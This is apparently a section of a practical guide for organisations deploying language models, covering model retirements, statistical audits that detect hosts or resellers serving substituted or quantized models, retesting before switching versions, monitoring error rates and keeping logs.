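A test result can go out of date soon after the test ends. The vendor may update or retire the model. A hosting company may quantize it (store its weights less precisely) to save money, or serve a cheaper model under the same name. A router, software that picks a model for each request, may send only some questions to the model the insurer tested.

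The insurer's documents and customers change too. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong and 9% of questions about floods. If 5% of questions are about floods, its overall error rate is 1.4%. If that share rises to 30% after a wet winter, the error rate rises to 3.4%, even though nobody has changed the software.

### Retirement schedules

Vendors announce retirements in advance, so a deployer can plan for them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Recent and upcoming retirements include the following.

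| Model | Notice date | Shutdown date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have only three months between notice and shutdown, so a deployer should plan around the listed date rather than the general promise. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a list that software can read, which the insurer could have a program check every day.

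Cloud companies may set their own retirement dates for the models they host. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for removal from its service on 30 November 2026, more than six months before the earliest dates on Anthropic's schedule. A host may also replace a model before retiring it. According to the tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before it retired those deployments.

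Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* notes that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. A deployer should therefore expect to test and approve a new model about once a year, even if it is happy with the old one.

### Comparing a host with the published model

A company that rents an open-weight model can compare the host's version with the developer's published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same source.

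The tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. Software compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their text matches. If the models are the same, a reply from the endpoint should match a reply from the reference about as often as two replies from the reference match each other. The test combines the average matches into one number:

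discrepancy = match within reference + match within endpoint − 2 × match between them

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the software shuffles the labels "endpoint" and "reference" many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the outputs differ.

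In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

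*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's chance of detecting quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate. It also warns that honest hosts can fail the test because they run the same model with different software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether an endpoint is running the same model as a local copy. The test sends 100 ordinary user questions to the endpoint only once each, but collects 100 answers to each question from the local copy, or 10,000 in total. It scores every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens each token came. For each question, it then finds the percentile of the endpoint's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, these percentiles should be spread evenly,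 with about ten of the 100 questions in each tenth of the range.

Zhu and colleagues considered a host that sends some requests to a quantized model. They averaged the test's chance of detecting this over every possible share of requests sent to that model. For three small models quantized to 4 bits, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit versions it was only 5% to 13%, so the test would probably miss mild quantization.

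The rank-based test is less sensitive to formatting than model equality testing. Model equality testing flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply, while the rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time. But the rank-based test requires a local copy of the model, and the largest open-weight models can need 16 specialized chips to run.

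Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, avoid the local copy by using a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own, which must reveal its token probabilities. They send 12 prompts to the host, making 600 calls in all, and keep one token from each reply. They then compare how often each token appears with the probability that the trusted endpoint gave it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

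*D* = Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

where *qᵢ* is the host's share for token *i* and *pᵢ* is the trusted probability. If the trusted endpoint gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, while the host's replies split evenly, *D* is about 0.09. It is zero if the shares match exactly.

After a correction for chance, DeepSeek's official service scored about zero, while six other hosts of its models scored between 0.12 and 0.57, all significantly different from the official service. The test cannot show whether a host used an older version, quantized the model or ran it with different software. The scores also had little relation to accuracy on a set of hard science questions.

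An average can also hide occasional severe faults. Wu and colleagues therefore collected 20 longer outputs from each host, which took 10,000 more calls to the trusted endpoint per host. DigitalOcean had the second-lowest average score of the six hosts but the most extreme individual outputs. Any host could still evade both parts of the test by recognizing the prompts and sending them to the genuine model.

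### Checking a reseller of a closed model

A company that buys a closed model through a reseller cannot compare weights, but it can often query the vendor's official endpoint. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares which obscure facts the reseller's model and the official one recall.

They ask the official model for little-known figures, such as the boiling points of rare chemicals, and keep the questions it answers the same way each time. The answers need not be correct, because a mistake that only one model repeats also helps identify that model. They then ask the official model the same questions again to see how often it contradicts its stored answers, and flag a reseller only if its model contradicts those answers significantly more often.

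Claude Sonnet 4.6's new answers, for example, disagreed with about 1.3% of its 224 stored answers. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. One reseller passed with answers that disagreed with 5.4% of the stored ones, while two others failed, with rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Once the questions were ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were selling Claude models.

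KBF is less reliable when a reseller replaces the model for only some requests. With two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate only when the reseller diverted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. It also missed 13 of 85 cases in which the substitute was more expensive than the advertised model. Few resellers would make such a substitution on purpose, but if it happened, the insurer's old test results would no longer apply.

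Different settings can also make the same model look like another. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, the randomness or the attached documents, model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials where the model had not changed, while KBF raised none. The outputs did differ in those trials, so a deployer using an equality test should keep every setting identical.

### What a deployer can check about the vendor

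If the insurer buys directly from the vendor of a closed model, it has no independent copy to compare with the endpoint. It can find out whether the endpoint has changed since its test, but not whether the vendor was serving the advertised model to begin with.

To check whether the model has changed, the insurer can use model equality testing to compare new replies with a set it saved earlier. If the endpoint returns token probabilities, the insurer can track those too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that this can reveal changes as small as one step of further training.

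*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output tokens alone. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. With randomness turned down, even a small change to the model can noticeably shift which token it picks on these prompts. It costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. However, Anthropic no longer lets customers adjust the randomness of its newer models, so the insurer may not be able to use the method on them.

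Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* a way for a vendor to let customers check which model it is running. The vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes which model it claims to run without revealing the weights, and records the scores behind each token it picks. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the replies. The vendor then recalculates the scores with the committed model at full precision and proves how far they differ from the recorded ones. Quantizing or substituting the model causes larger differences than the small ones caused by rounding.

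In tests, a proof exposed between 42% and 99% of replies from a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from a quantized one. An auditor can make up for a low rate by checking more requests. If a vendor cheats on 10% of requests and a proof exposes 1% of those, auditing 3,000 requests a day gives a 95% chance of exposing at least one that day. To protect honest vendors from false alarms, Guo and colleagues would accuse a vendor only after four flags in a day. This lowers the daily chance of catching the cheating vendor to about 35%, but the auditor would still almost certainly catch it within a month.

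The record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. A vendor that cheated on far fewer requests, or recognized the auditor, could still escape detection. Guo and colleagues ran the system with open-weight models on their own machines. A deployer could use it on a commercial service only if the vendor took part.

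| Whom the deployer is checking | Methods it can use | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Host of an open-weight model | Model equality testing, the rank-based test, Ventor-QTest | The outputs resemble those of the published model |
| Reseller of a closed model | KBF | The reseller's answers resemble those of the vendor's endpoint |
| Vendor of a closed model | Comparison with earlier outputs or token probabilities | The test found no change since the earlier date |
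| Vendor that provides proofs | IMMACULATE | The vendor probably ran the model it committed to on most requests |

### When the model stays the same but the product gets worse

The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 show why a deployer also has to test the whole system. Anthropic reduced the product's default reasoning, asked Claude for shorter replies, and, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026).

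InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes behind the complaints affected different groups of users at different times, so users reported very different symptoms. None of the changes affected the API, so an identity test run there would have detected no change throughout.

Customers' own records were more useful. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published in early April an analysis of 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. Anthropic fixed the last of the problems on 20 April.

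### Retesting before a switch

The insurer should request a fixed version of the model where the vendor offers one. A fixed version does not protect against hosting faults or new filters, so the insurer also needs a stored set of test questions with graded answers. It should rerun the set whenever it changes the model, prompt, search software, filters or documents, and perhaps monthly in case something has changed without its knowledge.

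The insurer should keep its test questions and results on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it had to move their tests. A new model can also break an old test. Newer Claude models, for example, return an error if a request sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to anything but its default. A claims handler also has to update the correct answers when policy wording changes.

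The total score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version got 12 of 400 questions wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong. The new version looks slightly better, but seven of its errors may be on questions the old version answered correctly. A claims handler should read those seven before the insurer approves the switch, because one might involve a deadline that affects thousands of customers.

The next step is a shadow run, in which the new version answers live questions but customers see only the old version's replies. OpenAI similarly advises its own customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost. The new version should have read-only access to tools during the trial, or both versions might carry out the same action.

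Like a paired test for bias, a shadow run needs fewer cases than a comparison of separate samples. Suppose the new version would correct 1% of all answers and introduce errors in another 3%, raising the error rate from 2% to 4%. About 780 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The claims handler has to read only the pairs of answers that differ in substance.

The employer can run the new version of its ranking tool on past applications and see who enters or leaves the interview list. It should also repeat its paired tests for bias. It should not change versions partway through ranking the applicants for one post, because scores from the two versions might not be comparable.

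Before the switch, the insurer should write down what would make it return to the old version, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the error rate on the stored test, or any reply that promises a payment. It can go back only while the old version is available, so it should switch well before the retirement date. With 60 days' notice, it could spend three weeks on the stored test and shadow run and still have more than a month to reverse the decision. Once the old version is retired, its fallback might be a search box and a transfer to staff.

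### How many live answers to check

Small changes in an error rate take a lot of checking to detect. The formula used earlier for selection rates also works here. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 4% one, the insurer needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

checked answers from before the change and another 1,140 from after it. A team that checks 50 answers a week would take about 23 weeks to collect each sample.

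The team can notice a large change much sooner, for example by raising an alarm whenever it finds four or more wrong answers among the week's 50.

| True error rate | Wrong answers expected in 50 | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 4% | 2 | 14% |
| 10% | 5 | 75% |
| 20% | 10 | 99% |

If the error rate stays at 2%, the team will get about one false alarm a year. If it rises to 4%, the alarm will go off after about seven weeks on average. A single alarm does not prove that anything has changed, so the team should check several hundred more answers before deciding whether to switch models.

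Waiting can cost far more than checking. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 4% adds about 880 wrong answers in 23 weeks. At the invented loss of $500 per wrong answer used earlier, that would cost about $440,000, while 1,140 checks at $2 each would cost $2,280. The insurer should therefore check many more answers in the first week after a known change, and can return to 50 a week if the results are good.

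If the insurer keeps its old replies, a claims handler can wait until an alarm goes off to grade the "before" sample, drawn at random from the months before the alarm. The insurer should also compare results by type of question, in case a flood has changed what customers ask.

### Logs and incident records

For each reply, the log should record:

- the date and time, the question and the reply
- the model version requested and the version named in the response
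- the versions of the system prompt, filters and software
- the passages that the search returned, with their dates
- any tool calls, and any correction by a reviewer

The model name in the response is the provider's claim, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a dishonest host could repeat the name the customer requested. The name still helps the insurer notice an announced upgrade or a fallback to another model. Logs also contain personal data, so the insurer should limit who can read them. It should keep them long enough to cover a claim that fails months after the assistant answered.

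Suppose a customer complains that the assistant said customers had 60 days to report a theft when the policy allows 30. Staff check the log and see that the search returned last year's policy wording. They can find every other reply that used the same passage and write to those customers before their deadlines pass. Without the log, the insurer could correct only the one answer it knew about.

The insurer should keep a separate incident record of when the error began, how staff found it, whom it affected, what caused it and what they changed. It should also add the customer's question, in the customer's own words, to the stored test, so that any later version that repeats the mistake fails the test before customers use that version.
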